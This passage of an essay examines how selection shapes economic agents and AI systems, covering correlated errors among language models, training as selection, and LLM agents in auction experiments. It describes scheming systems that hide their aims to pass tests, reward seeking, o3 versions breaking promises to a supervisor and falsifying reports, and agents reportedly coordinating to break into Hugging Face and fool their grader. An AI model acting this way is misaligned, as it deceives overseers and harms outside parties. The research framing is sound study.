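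The same kind of students also seemed more rational under substitutes, where 49 per cent had rational expectations after the cut, compared with 26 per cent under complements. Fehr and Tyran attribute this to the much larger errors that backward-looking expectations caused under substitutes. In one mix of players, someone who expected last period's price would be wrong by 17 units under substitutes but only 2 under complements. When people do best by matching each other, someone who follows a mistaken crowd is nearly right, so they lose little and may not notice the mistake. Learning and selection can therefore do least to remove the errors that spread most easily.

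Economists still disagree about what causes the slow adjustment. In *Does Money Illusion Matter?* (2014), Petersen and Winn repeated a version of the 2001 experiment and concluded that most of it came from the difficulty of the task and only a minor part from money illusion. Fehr and Tyran replied in the same journal that money illusion played an important role in both sets of data. In *Price Stickiness and Strategic Uncertainty* (2023), Funaki, Kawamura and colleagues removed the distinction between real and nominal payoffs and the need to calculate a best response, but prices were still slow to fall under complements.

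The size of the gap between complements and substitutes is less certain. *The Effects of Focal Points and the Strategic Environment* (2018) argues that some numbers in the payoff tables attracted participants' attention differently in the two versions. Changing this reduced the gap in initial price adjustment by 59 per cent. Matching behaviour can slow a market, but the effect is probably smaller than the 2007 experiment suggested.

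In these experiments, prices eventually reached equilibrium, but a temporary mistake can have permanent effects if a market has more than one equilibrium. Fehr and Tyran also ran a game with a low-price equilibrium that was best for everyone and a high-price one with larger nominal payoffs but smaller real ones. Groups that saw real payoffs soon reached the better equilibrium, while groups that saw nominal payoffs gradually settled on the worse one. Several participants tried to move their group to the better equilibrium by charging very low prices, but this was expensive and they gave up.

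### When traders can correct a price

Thomas Russell and Richard Thaler argued in 1985 that even competitive markets do not always remove the effects of irrational behaviour. Suppose two brands of lamp are identical, but some people believe one is better and pay $12 for it when the other costs $8. A buyer who knows they are identical can save $4 by choosing the cheaper lamp, but this does not stop others from paying $12. The price will fall only if somebody can sell more of the expensive lamps.

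In financial markets, traders can sometimes do this by short selling, which means borrowing an asset, selling it, and buying it back later to return it. Buying where a price is too low and selling where it is too high is called arbitrage. Arbitrage makes traders' actions substitutes, because when mistaken traders buy more, others gain more by selling.

Fehr and Tyran illustrate the importance of short selling with an experiment by Ganguly, Kagel and Moser (2000). Participants traded an asset that paid either 500 or 50 francs. In one condition, the asset had a 15 per cent chance of paying 500, and an analyst who was right 80 per cent of the time predicted which payment it would make. If the analyst predicted the high payment, its chance rose to only 41 per cent, because most such predictions were false alarms. The asset was then worth about 235 francs on average. But most participants ignored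 the 15 per cent and relied on the analyst's 80 per cent accuracy, which made the asset seem worth 410.

Traders who understood the problem wanted to sell, but they could sell only the units they already owned, and the market price stayed much closer to the mistaken value. In another condition, the high payment was initially 85 per cent likely and the analyst predicted the low one. The correct value was about 314 francs, and people who ignored the original odds valued the asset at 140. The better-informed traders now wanted to buy, and each had enough money to buy every unit in the market. The price was much closer to the correct value, even though many participants still made the same mistake.

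Somebody still has to know the correct value for the market price to be right. Kluger and Wyatt (2003) ran six-trader markets based on a probability puzzle that most people get wrong. Prices were usually close to correct if at least two of the six traders understood the puzzle, but only a quarter of the groups had that many.

Arbitrage also becomes harder when an asset lasts a long time, because traders then care about what others will pay for it later. In experiments by Smith, Suchanek and Williams (1988), the asset paid a dividend in each of 15 periods, and everyone knew its expected payout. Prices still rose far above the expected payout, and sometimes above the most the asset could pay, before they collapsed. When Ackert and colleagues (2002) allowed short selling in a similar market, the average price came very close to the expected payout.

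An informed trader may prefer to join a bubble. Fehr and Tyran cite research on Hoare's Bank, which knew that shares were overpriced during the South Sea Bubble of 1720 but bought them anyway, and earned more in two years than in the previous 20. Betting against a bubble is risky because the price may rise further before it falls, and nobody knows when other informed traders will start to sell. Professional fund managers may not be able to wait for the fall, since clients often withdraw their money after short-term losses. In these conditions, traders' actions become complements, meaning that each trader has more reason to buy when others are buying, and even those who know the correct value can help keep the price wrong.

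### When everyone makes the same mistake

Even without any interaction between people, their errors may fail to cancel because they have a common cause. Suppose n people make errors that are zero on average, each with variance σ², and that the correlation between any two people's errors is r. The variance of their average error is

σ²(r + (1 − r) / n)

The formula follows because the sum of the errors contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², and averaging divides the total by n². As n grows, the second term disappears but r remains. The typical size of the average error is the square root of this variance, so for 1,000 people it is:

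| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the average, relative to one person's | Number of independent people who would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 32% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 1.1 |

When 10,000 households bought bread at random and independently of one another, their total purchases were practically certain to fall after the price rose. If the changes in their purchases had a correlation of 0.5 instead, the total would have roughly a one in four chance of rising.

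Large language models are likely to make correlated errors, because many AI agents are copies of a few models and different companies' models learn from similar text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 349 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In another set of 71 models, the figure was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing.

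Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger fraction of them.

These percentages are not the r in the formula. Guessing is also a lenient comparison, because some wrong answers are tempting to everyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a question with how often other models choose it. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well applicants suited various jobs, and compared their ratings with a person's. This let them measure a true correlation, which was about 0.65 between models from different companies. That figure may be somewhat too high, since any mistake by the person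 makes all the models appear wrong in the same direction.

They then simulated 20 firms that each ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interviews. In the simulation, about 20 per cent received none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, but an applicant whom one model underrated was also less likely to get an interview from other firms.

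Other studies measure the correlation between errors in numerical estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula, averaging the forecasts of a large group leaves 32 to 55 per cent of one forecaster's typical error at the human correlations, and 88 per cent at the models'. The comparison is rough because the people answered different questions. Even good forecasters err in the same direction when an unlikely event happens, so the correlation depends partly on how many such events a set of questions contains.

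Copies of one model share more errors than different models do. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough estimates of unknown quantities. Across four data sets, the correlation between two answers was 0.73 to 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.37 to 0.60 when they came from different models. Repeated answers to a question varied independently around the model's usual answer, so averaging many of them removed the random variation but left any error in the usual answer.

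Using several models helps, but not very much. On one of these data sets, the correlations were 0.91 within a model and 0.59 between models. With these correlations, the average of 1,000 copies of one model would have 95 per cent of a single copy's typical error. Splitting the 1,000 copies equally among five models would lower this to about 81 per cent, and adding more models could not bring it below 77 per cent.

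The correlation also depends on the task. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), models from Anthropic and Google estimated how strongly various factors affect an outcome. Their errors had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99, based on only 34 estimates. This was partly because of a shared confusion between a factor's overall association with the outcome and its effect when the other factors stay the same.

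Shared errors were less common in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), where models translated descriptions of programming problems into precise logical statements. When two translations into the same formal language were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning in 25 per cent of cases on one set of problems and 10 per cent on another. Using two different formal languages lowered these figures to 22 and 6 per cent. Developers can therefore reduce shared errors somewhat by having systems approach a problem in different ways.

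Correlation also makes a group less likely to contain anyone who can correct the others. Suppose a market's prices are right if at least two of six traders understand some piece of news, and each trader has a 40 per cent chance of understanding it. If their chances are independent, at least two understand it 77 per cent of the time. If all six are copies of one model and always succeed or fail together, the figure falls to 40 per cent.

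A prediction that relies on errors averaging out is therefore much less trustworthy for a large group of AI agents than its size suggests. But shared errors can make a group easier to predict. If 1,000 agents are copies of one model, researchers can test a few copies and learn a good deal about how the whole group will err in similar situations, which they could not do with 1,000 people who make unrelated mistakes.

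## Training and deployment as selection on AI systems

Developers train a modern AI system by strengthening whatever works on the tasks they have chosen, rather than by writing the rules it follows, and they usually can't say in detail how it reaches its answers. Someone predicting the system is in much the same position as Alchian's economist, who knew which road out of Chicago had petrol but nothing else about the drivers leaving the city. One approach is to work out which behaviour training rewards and assume that the system will behave that way.

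### How training strengthens what works

A large language model is a neural network that computes its output using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that can continue almost any document. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make it good at particular tasks. The model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) lists the starting model, the reward function and the set of tasks as the three ingredients of this training.

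Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a programming problem and two of them pass the tests. If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, the average reward is 0.2. A common method compares each attempt's reward with this average, so the two successes count as +0.8 each and the eight failures as −0.2 each. For every weight, the algorithm calculates whether a small increase would have made the successful attempts more likely, and adjusts the weight accordingly. This strengthens the computations that contributed to success. But the algorithm reinforces every step of a successful attempt, whether or not it mattered. If both successful attempts began with a joke, jokes become more likely too, at least until later attempts show that they make no difference.

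The parts of the selection argument have counterparts here, both inside a single model and in the market for models:

| | Firms in a market | Computations inside a model | Whole models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Prices, techniques, routines | Ways of attempting a task | Versions and rival products |
| What keeps it in existence | Habit, reinvestment, imitation | The model's weights | Copies of the weights, and imitation by rivals |
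| Criterion | Realized profit | Reward | Developers' tests, then customers' choices |
| Selection environment | The market so far | Training tasks and graders | Tests and past use |

Nobody chooses what a market selects for, but the developer of an AI system decides what training rewards and can change it at any time. However, developers have to express what they want as a score that a computer can calculate, and training will improve that score even if it is a poor measure of what they want.

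Bankruptcy removes a firm without changing its competitors, whereas a training update changes the model itself in a direction calculated to raise reward. This is closer to trial and error, which Alchian doubted firms could use, partly because conditions change between trials. Developers can largely avoid that problem by having a model attempt the same task many times under identical conditions. But small improvements can still leave a model at a local peak, like Alchian's nearsighted grasshopper, which can climb to the top of one rock but may not reach the top of the mound.

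Training also involves far more trials than competition among firms, so a change that would take centuries among firms can happen quickly. If each training update raises the odds of a behaviour by 1 per cent, the behaviour goes from 1 per cent of attempts to half in about 460 updates, which might take a company days or weeks.

Reward can strengthen a behaviour only if the model sometimes tries it, however many trials there are. In 10,000 attempts, a model will almost certainly try something it does once in a thousand attempts. If it does something once in ten million attempts, the chance that it will try it at all is about 0.1 per cent. Winter raised the same point about firms.

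### The behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, turned this kind of reasoning into a general method in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). Their unit of selection is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside an AI system that influences its actions. For example, a cleaning robot might have a pattern that makes it reach for any rubbish in the middle of its view. A pattern's influence is the difference it makes to what the system does, and a pattern is selected when it gains influence because of the behaviour it produces.

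Their main tool is a diagram of causes and effects. For a simple coding system, the chain runs as follows:

1. A cognitive pattern affects what the system does in a training task.
2. The system's actions determine how many tests its code passes and what score it gets from a reward model, which is another AI system trained to judge answers.
3. The two results add up to the reward.
4. Training strengthens the patterns that led to high reward, so they have influence in deployment, when people use the system for real work.
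5. That influence has further effects on the world, perhaps including more power for the system.

To predict whether training will favour a pattern, we ask what actions it would lead to and follow the chain to step 4. Some effects of those actions don't lead to step 4. For example, suppose the training program also writes the reward into a log file. A pattern that aims to make the logged number large will gain influence if it does so by passing tests, but not if it edits the file, because the training algorithm doesn't use the file.

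Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motivation that would earn the most reward possible in this setting. Systems they call fitness-seekers want the reward itself or the influence that follows from it. Those they call schemers want something at step 5, such as long-term power or, in the standard example, as many paperclips as possible. Schemers would pursue reward because they need influence in deployment to reach that goal. The third kind is a patchwork of narrower aims that together happen to earn full reward, such as passing whatever tests are present, flattering the reward model, and closing every bracket.

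All three behave alike in training, but Mallen and Shlegeris expect them to behave differently elsewhere. Developers could tell some of them apart with what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, credibly offering the system a high reward for doing something harmful.

| Situation | Seeks reward | Seeks influence | Seeks a distant goal | Patchwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training task with a faulty test | Satisfies the test | Satisfies the test | Satisfies the test | Satisfies the test |
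| Honest test | Takes the reward | Declines, to avoid removal | Probably declines, to avoid removal | Depends on its aims |
| Safe chance to take lasting control | Takes it if that raises the current reward | Plausibly takes it | Takes it | Depends on its aims |

Winter's objection applies here too. These systems have identical records until conditions change, just as the lamp workshops all charged $12 until costs rose.

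A system with the motivation developers want may not earn the most reward. Suppose 2 per cent of the training problems have a faulty test that rejects the right answer. A system that always writes the code its developers intended can succeed on at most 98 per cent of the problems, while one that writes whatever the tests accept can succeed on all of them. Developers can repair the tests. They can also tell the system during training that it may exploit faulty tests, so that a system that follows instructions loses no reward. Researchers call this second approach inoculation prompting.

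When Mallen and Shlegeris say that a system has a motivation, they mean that this description helps to predict its actions, not that any part of the network resembles a desire. Their model is therefore an as-if model, like Friedman's. But Friedman offered economists one hypothesis, that firms maximize returns, while this model gives several that fit the same past behavior and predict different future behavior.

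### What reward leaves undecided

If several motivations earn the same reward, the one a system ends up with depends on what the network learns most easily, which Mallen and Shlegeris compare to a Bayesian's prior probabilities. Training does not separate patterns that produce identical behaviour, just as traders who place identical bets keep the same shares of wealth however long the market runs.

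They list considerations that point in different directions. A single aim that applies everywhere may take less of the network to store than hundreds of special rules, which favours seeking reward or a distant goal. Special rules are quicker to apply, which favours a patchwork of such rules. There are far more possible distant goals than ways of seeking reward, so a randomly chosen motivation might well be a distant goal. One reader objected that such counting proves nothing without an account of how neural networks learn. The objection seems right, since we can infer little about which goals a network is likely to form from how many are possible.

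*Fitness-Seekers*, another Redwood Research essay, gives a reason to expect fewer schemers. A schemer needs an extra step of reasoning because it seeks reward only while this serves its goal. In training, seeking reward always serves that goal, so the step goes unused. The essay suggests that the step may gradually disappear, leaving a system that simply seeks reward or influence.

Pretraining may matter more than any of this. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns from its training text to simulate many different characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On this account, later training selects among characters that people have already written about, few of whom care about a grader's score. Mallen and Shlegeris agree that pretraining strongly affects current models, but expect this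 effect to fade as companies use more reinforcement learning.

A simple mathematical model, *Physics of RL*, looks at when seeking reward would win. In each training task, the system reasons about how to get reward with probability p, and otherwise relies on skills specific to that task. Its expected reward is

ps + (1 − p)k

where s is its average reward when it reasons about reward and k is its average reward when it does not. Training raises p if s is larger than k, but it also improves both skills with practice. Suppose s starts at 0.6, k at 0.5 and p at one in a thousand. With only one kind of task, the system practises the specific skill 999 times for every attempt that involves thinking about reward. Then k may overtake s before p has grown much, and the habit of thinking about reward never spreads.

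When training covers thousands of kinds of task, the system gets little practice at each, but anything it learns about seeking reward may help in all of them. The model therefore predicts that reward-seeking takes over once training is varied enough, and that training must be more varied if reward-seeking is rarer at the start. This assumes that reward-seeking carries over between tasks better than other skills do. General skills such as arithmetic also carry over, so the prediction may fail where those skills are enough to do the tasks well.

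The order of events can also matter. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a system that tries a crude way of cheating early in training, is penalized, and never tries the subtler version that would have been rewarded. They accept that their model will help little if training often works like this, because it treats training as one repeated situation. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls the general pattern "rich-get-richer", since strategies that a model tries early earn reward and crowd out the others. Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, suggest that if training can only reward or penalize the motivations a model happens to try, developers may be able to influence which ones it tries without giving up any reward.

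### Testing, reflection and culture

Selection continues after training. Companies test their models before release and may give more training to those that misbehave. This penalizes some motivations that training favours. But a system with the goal of being deployed has a reason to behave well in the tests, whatever its other goals.

Suppose that out of 100 training runs, 60 produce systems that seek reward, 10 produce systems that hide their aims in order to be deployed, and 30 produce what the developers intended. If tests catch 90 per cent of the first group, 10 per cent of the second and none of the third, 45 systems pass: 6 that seek reward, 9 that hide their aims and 30 that are as intended. The tests have helped, because the share with unwanted aims has fallen from 70 per cent to 33 per cent, but the share that hides its aims has doubled from 10 per cent to 20 per cent. Redwood Research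 worries most about a company retraining until its tests find nothing wrong. That could teach the system to recognize the tests, and competition gives companies a reason to take the risk.

Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, where the original essay appeared, objected that it leaves out reflection. A capable enough system might think about its aims and revise them, and Habryka expects this to be one of the main influences on what powerful systems want. Redwood Research agrees that reflection could change a lot. A system that cares only about its current reward has little reason to preserve that aim, but a system with even a weak long-term goal has a reason to preserve that goal. The idea of reward may also stop making sense to a system that could set its own reward. These arguments are speculative, but if they are right, knowing what training rewarded may not be enough to predict a system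 that has had time to think.

Behaviour can also spread between running copies without any change to their weights. Mallen and Shlegeris imagine a memory that every copy of a system can read and add to. Notes that lead copies to write similar notes would become common, whatever their effect on reward. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a real case with some of these features. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a cybersecurity task, each in its own isolated environment. The agents found that they could all reach one internal software registry, turned it into a message board, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of their activity was aimed at understanding or fooling the program that graded them, although some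 agents refused to take part. Nobody has established how much of this behaviour came from training and how much from the messages.

### Separating what a system does from what it aims at

Researchers can tell two goals apart if they find a situation in which the goals lead to different actions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same behaviors are best for both in every situation it contains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a well-known example in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent could still navigate competently, but it had learned a different goal from the one the researchers intended.

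Such a situation is harder to find for a language model that may be trying to please its grader, because the model does what the developers want whenever the grader rewards that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by changing what models believed about the grader. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed.

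The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that required a certain editing tool, but each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's honesty depended largely on what it believed about the grader. An observer who saw only the late version that broke its promise 9 per cent of the time would miss this and think that version fairly honest. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could falsify a report.

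The experimenters also tried harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set two of these other authorities against each other, the results changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

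Højmark and colleagues point out that they studied a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. Training on the invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Their method can detect a concern with the grader, but it cannot distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it for some further purpose, since both would follow the grader. Of the three kinds of motivation, these two differ most in how dangerous they would be.

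In much simpler systems, researchers can vary the whole training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most of the agents then had a second stage of training with a different object. After training, Brown and Young tested each agent in mazes with two objects, in pairs it had not seen before, and recorded which it reached first. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did, although both had identified the target equally well in training. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the result considerably. A prediction based only on the most recent reward would have missed these effects of earlier training.

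### Does strong optimization produce rational agents?

Several writers have predicted that any sufficiently capable system will look like the rational agent of economic theory, whatever its aim. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improving systems converge on a design that comes from John von Neumann's work on microeconomics. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) added that such systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions, which give every outcome a number, and will approximate rational economic behaviour.

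The usual example is an agent with circular preferences. Suppose an AI purchasing agent prefers supplier B to A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay $5 each time to switch to a supplier it prefers. It can pay $15 for three switches and end up with its original supplier. A system that could inspect and rewrite itself would have a reason to remove this flaw, because the flaw wastes money that the system could spend on any of its aims. In a talk also called *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro said that if developers tried to forbid such changes, a powerful system would look for a way around the ban, for example by building another system to do the forbidden work.

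Omohundro's mechanism is self-correction, which does not need competition. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related argument about outside pressure in *Sufficiently Optimized Agents Appear Coherent*, an article on the website Arbital. He argued that a process that strongly optimizes an agent for results will remove the wasteful patterns that people could recognize. The agent will then look to people as if it had consistent beliefs and a utility function, even if its inner workings are quite different. This is Friedman's argument with training in place of competition. Enke's condition also applies, so the pressure must be strong enough that wasteful agents do not survive.

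Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2018 that consistency alone predicts almost nothing. A robot that only twitches can count as maximizing utility if we assign a value of one to the exact history in which it twitches and zero to every other. To predict that an AI system will pursue goals such as acquiring resources, we need a further reason to think its utility function is about things like resources. Mallen and Shlegeris accept the same point about their own model, since one could describe any behaviour as a collection of sufficiently narrow motivations.

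In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked a different step. Writers on AI often cite theorems as proof that any agent without a utility function can end up with an outcome it considers worse than another it could have had. Thornley argues that no theorem shows this. Suppose an agent prefers a new lamp to a scratched one, but has no preference between a chair and either lamp. No utility function fits these attitudes, because the chair would need the same value as both lamps, and the new lamp must have a higher value than the scratched one. The agent might swap the new lamp for the chair, and then the chair for the scratched lamp, which leaves it worse off. But it can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It then keeps the chair, which it doesn't consider worse than the new lamp.

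Pressure against waste therefore does not force every agent to become a utility maximizer. Even the purchasing agent's circular preferences will disappear only if something penalizes them, and training won't do so if it never includes an offer to switch from C back to A. Mallen and Shlegeris note that selection acts only on the situations that arise in training, testing and use, so it may produce systems that are consistent in those situations but not in general. Yudkowsky's side can answer that companies want systems that handle an ever wider range of tasks, which leaves fewer situations where a harmful flaw would go unpenalized.

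Training can also produce consistent choices without penalising inconsistent ones. For each of their maze agents, Brown and Young scored every object and predicted that the agent would usually choose the higher-scoring object in a pair. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the rest. The training had not rewarded consistent choices between these pairs. Presumably the agents were consistent because they responded to the same few shapes and colours everywhere. A system could therefore be consistent enough to predict in new situations without wanting what its developers rewarded.

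### Competition among whole systems

Once developers release a model, customers decide how widely it is used, and companies build on the models that sell. This resembles the market selection economists describe more closely than training does, because nobody sets the criterion for the whole market.

The economist Robin Hanson took this furthest in *The Age of Em* (2016), which forecasts a society where companies can scan human brains and run them as software. Hanson calls these minds "ems", short for emulations. Much of the forecast follows from ems being cheap to copy. If an em's work earns $10 an hour and the computer that runs it costs $1 an hour, anyone with access to a copy can profit by running another, and people will keep doing so until wages fall to about $1. Ems that refuse to work for so little, or that work less well, will then earn too little to keep running. Hanson concludes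 that most ems would be copies of a small number of exceptionally productive people, and would work long hours for little more than the cost of their hardware.

Enke expected competition to raise the standard for survival in this way, and the process needs the same conditions here. Hanson assumes that regulation is weak and that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them, so ems keep recognizably human personalities. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that the people who make ems would choose the most docile minds, and that the result would look more like slavery than a labour market. Competition between owners would still reward productivity, but which personalities survived would depend on who owned the copies and what the law allowed.

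Advanced AI has since come from training instead of brain scanning. Developers can retrain their models, so they are not limited to human personalities, as the employers in Hanson's scenario were. Hanson's reasoning about copies still applies to trained models. If several companies can run equally good systems, the price of the systems' work should fall towards the cost of computing. The same reasoning is much less useful for predicting what those systems will be like.

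In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection. There are many different systems, their traits persist because developers copy and build on earlier ones, and some spread more than others because more people adopt them. He therefore expects selection to favour systems that are good at spreading, including by deceiving people, gaining power or making themselves hard to switch off. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish because they help the system spread, without claiming that it has selfish feelings. Competition between companies adds to the pressure. If one company gets its work done faster by letting its AI agents act without waiting for human approval, its rivals may have to do the same.

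Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that selection on AI systems resembles the breeding of dogs more than the evolution of wolves. Breeders chose which animals reproduced, and often chose gentle ones. If developers and customers prefer obedient AI systems, even ruthless competition between companies can favour obedience. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AI systems began to reproduce without human supervision, as domestic animals do when they go feral.

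But breeders can select only for what they notice. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company explained that it had started using customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as part of the reward, and that this had probably contributed. Customers had selected for a trait that few of them would have asked for. OpenAI noticed within days and reversed the change, a kind of correction that natural selection lacks. Flattery is easy to see in a conversation, but customers would find it much harder to notice that a system behaves well only when it expects a grader to check.

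Brennan and colleagues use a formal model to work out which behaviour would survive among copied AI agents. In each generation, the environment rewards either finishing a task or following a rule of conduct, and the rewarded action is the same for every copy. Copies that took that action multiply, and the rest disappear. If the environment rewards the task 80 per cent of the time, a single copy does best by always choosing the task. But if every copy does this, the population dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule, and it has only an 11 per cent chance of lasting ten generations. In the long run, a population grows fastest if 80 per cent of its copies choose the task and 20 per cent follow the rule, although its members then succeed only 68 per cent of the time.

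The arithmetic is the same as in the Kelly rule for betting, and Kuhle described the same danger for firms that all make the same choice. Brennan and colleagues note that the best division changes if copies face independent risks or if failure is not fatal. Companies rarely delete every copy of a model after one lapse, though a serious enough incident could lead them to withdraw it everywhere at once.

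In this model, selection favours whatever mixture of selfishness and good conduct the environment rewards, and later training can undo what earlier training taught. Suppose an agent estimates how often each action is rewarded by counting past rewards, starting with one imaginary reward for each. After 90 rewards for conduct and 10 for finishing tasks, it chooses the task 11 per cent of the time. If its developers then train it where only finished tasks earn reward, that figure rises to 36 per cent after 40 tasks and 50 per cent after 80. With ten times as much experience beforehand, the agent would need 800 such tasks to reach 50 per cent. After 50 such tasks, an agent that remembered only its last 50 rewards would have lost everything it had learned about conduct.

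## What AI agents do when they trade, set prices and copy one another

Economists use the perfectly rational agent as a simplified picture of people, but AI researchers have been trying to build one. Parkes and Wellman (2015) suggested in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems might fit the assumptions of economic theory better than people do. If so, an economist could predict these systems with an optimizing model without relying on market selection, because the systems would actually optimize.

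Researchers can test this by repeating economists' laboratory experiments with LLM agents, which are large language models set up to pursue a stated goal by taking actions such as posting prices.

### Language models in Smith's double auction

In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) put LLM agents into Vernon Smith's 1962 double auction, which has 11 buyers, 11 sellers and an equilibrium of six trades at $2. Buyers' values and sellers' costs both ranged from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, so the largest possible total gain from trade was $7.50.

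Each run had five rounds, and each agent could trade once per round. The software repeatedly picked an agent at random and let it post a price, which counted only if it improved on the best bid or ask so far. A round lasted at most 300 of these turns. The agents were told to maximize profit. They knew their own value or cost, saw all earlier offers, and could trade at a loss.

Struski and colleagues ran this market ten times with each of three models. The table compares the first round with the fifth. Price dispersion is the typical distance between trade prices and the equilibrium price, as a percentage of the equilibrium price.

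| Traders | Trades | Average price | Price dispersion | Allocative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, 1962) | 5 → 6 | $1.80 → $2.03 | 11.8 → 3.5 | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 → 6.2 | $2.33 → $2.13 | 27.6 → 11.7 | 79% → 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 → 4.1 | $1.94 → $2.24 | 24.7 → 28.1 | 83% → 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 → 3.5 | $2.00 → $1.82 | 20.1 → 15.6 | 47% → 67% |

None of the three markets fully converged to equilibrium. GPT-5.4 mini came closest and was the only model whose prices settled roughly as people's did. The larger GPT-5.4 did worst, with an efficiency between 36 and 67 per cent. Its average price in the first round was exactly $2, which on its own would have suggested that the market was in equilibrium, but the traders missed out on more than half of the possible gains.

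GPT-5.4 agents lost these gains by holding out for slightly better prices. They usually improved on the best offer by one cent, and hardly ever accepted a price until the gap between the best bid and the best ask had almost closed. If the best bid is $1.50 and the best ask is $2.50, a single trade takes about 100 successful offers, which is a third of the round. Each small step protects the agent's own profit but uses up a turn that another agent needed. Gemini agents accepted offers when the gap was still about 50 cents on average.

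The agents bargained hard only some of the time. When the other side of the market had posted the first offer, GPT-5.4 agents almost always opened at a price equal to their own value or cost, which offered the other side all of the profit.

Random traders that could not trade at a loss realized about 99 per cent of the possible gains in Gode and Sunder's auctions, more than any of these language models. A random trader doesn't hold out for a better price. A buyer who values a good at $3 and bids at random between zero and $3 will meet an ask of $2 one time in three. The comparison is inexact, because Gode and Sunder's programs traded under different rules and had many more chances to trade. But most of the gains that the LLM agents missed came from profitable deals they failed to make, and an instruction to maximize profit seems to have made this worse.

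More turns might have produced more trades. Struski and colleagues reply that a market that takes longer to reach equilibrium wastes gains along the way. They also warn that they did not design the experiment to measure the effect of model size. Some stronger models released since then have done much better in other auctions.

### Changing the rules and the information

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that if good rules can make nearly random traders efficient, rules should matter even more when the traders are programs whose strategies nobody can see. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) tested how much rules matter by having the same AI models trade under five sets of rules, with the same values and costs each time. Each market had four buyers and four sellers, and the best possible outcome was three trades.

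| Rules | Average efficiency, four models | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone submits one sealed price, and the market matches the best bids and asks | 89% | 98% | 100% |
| Double auction with one turn each | 72% | 89% | 35% |
| Sellers post fixed prices | 67% | 75% | 68% |
| Buyers post fixed prices | 66% | 86% | 60% |
| Random pairs make one proposal each | 56% | 57% | 81% |

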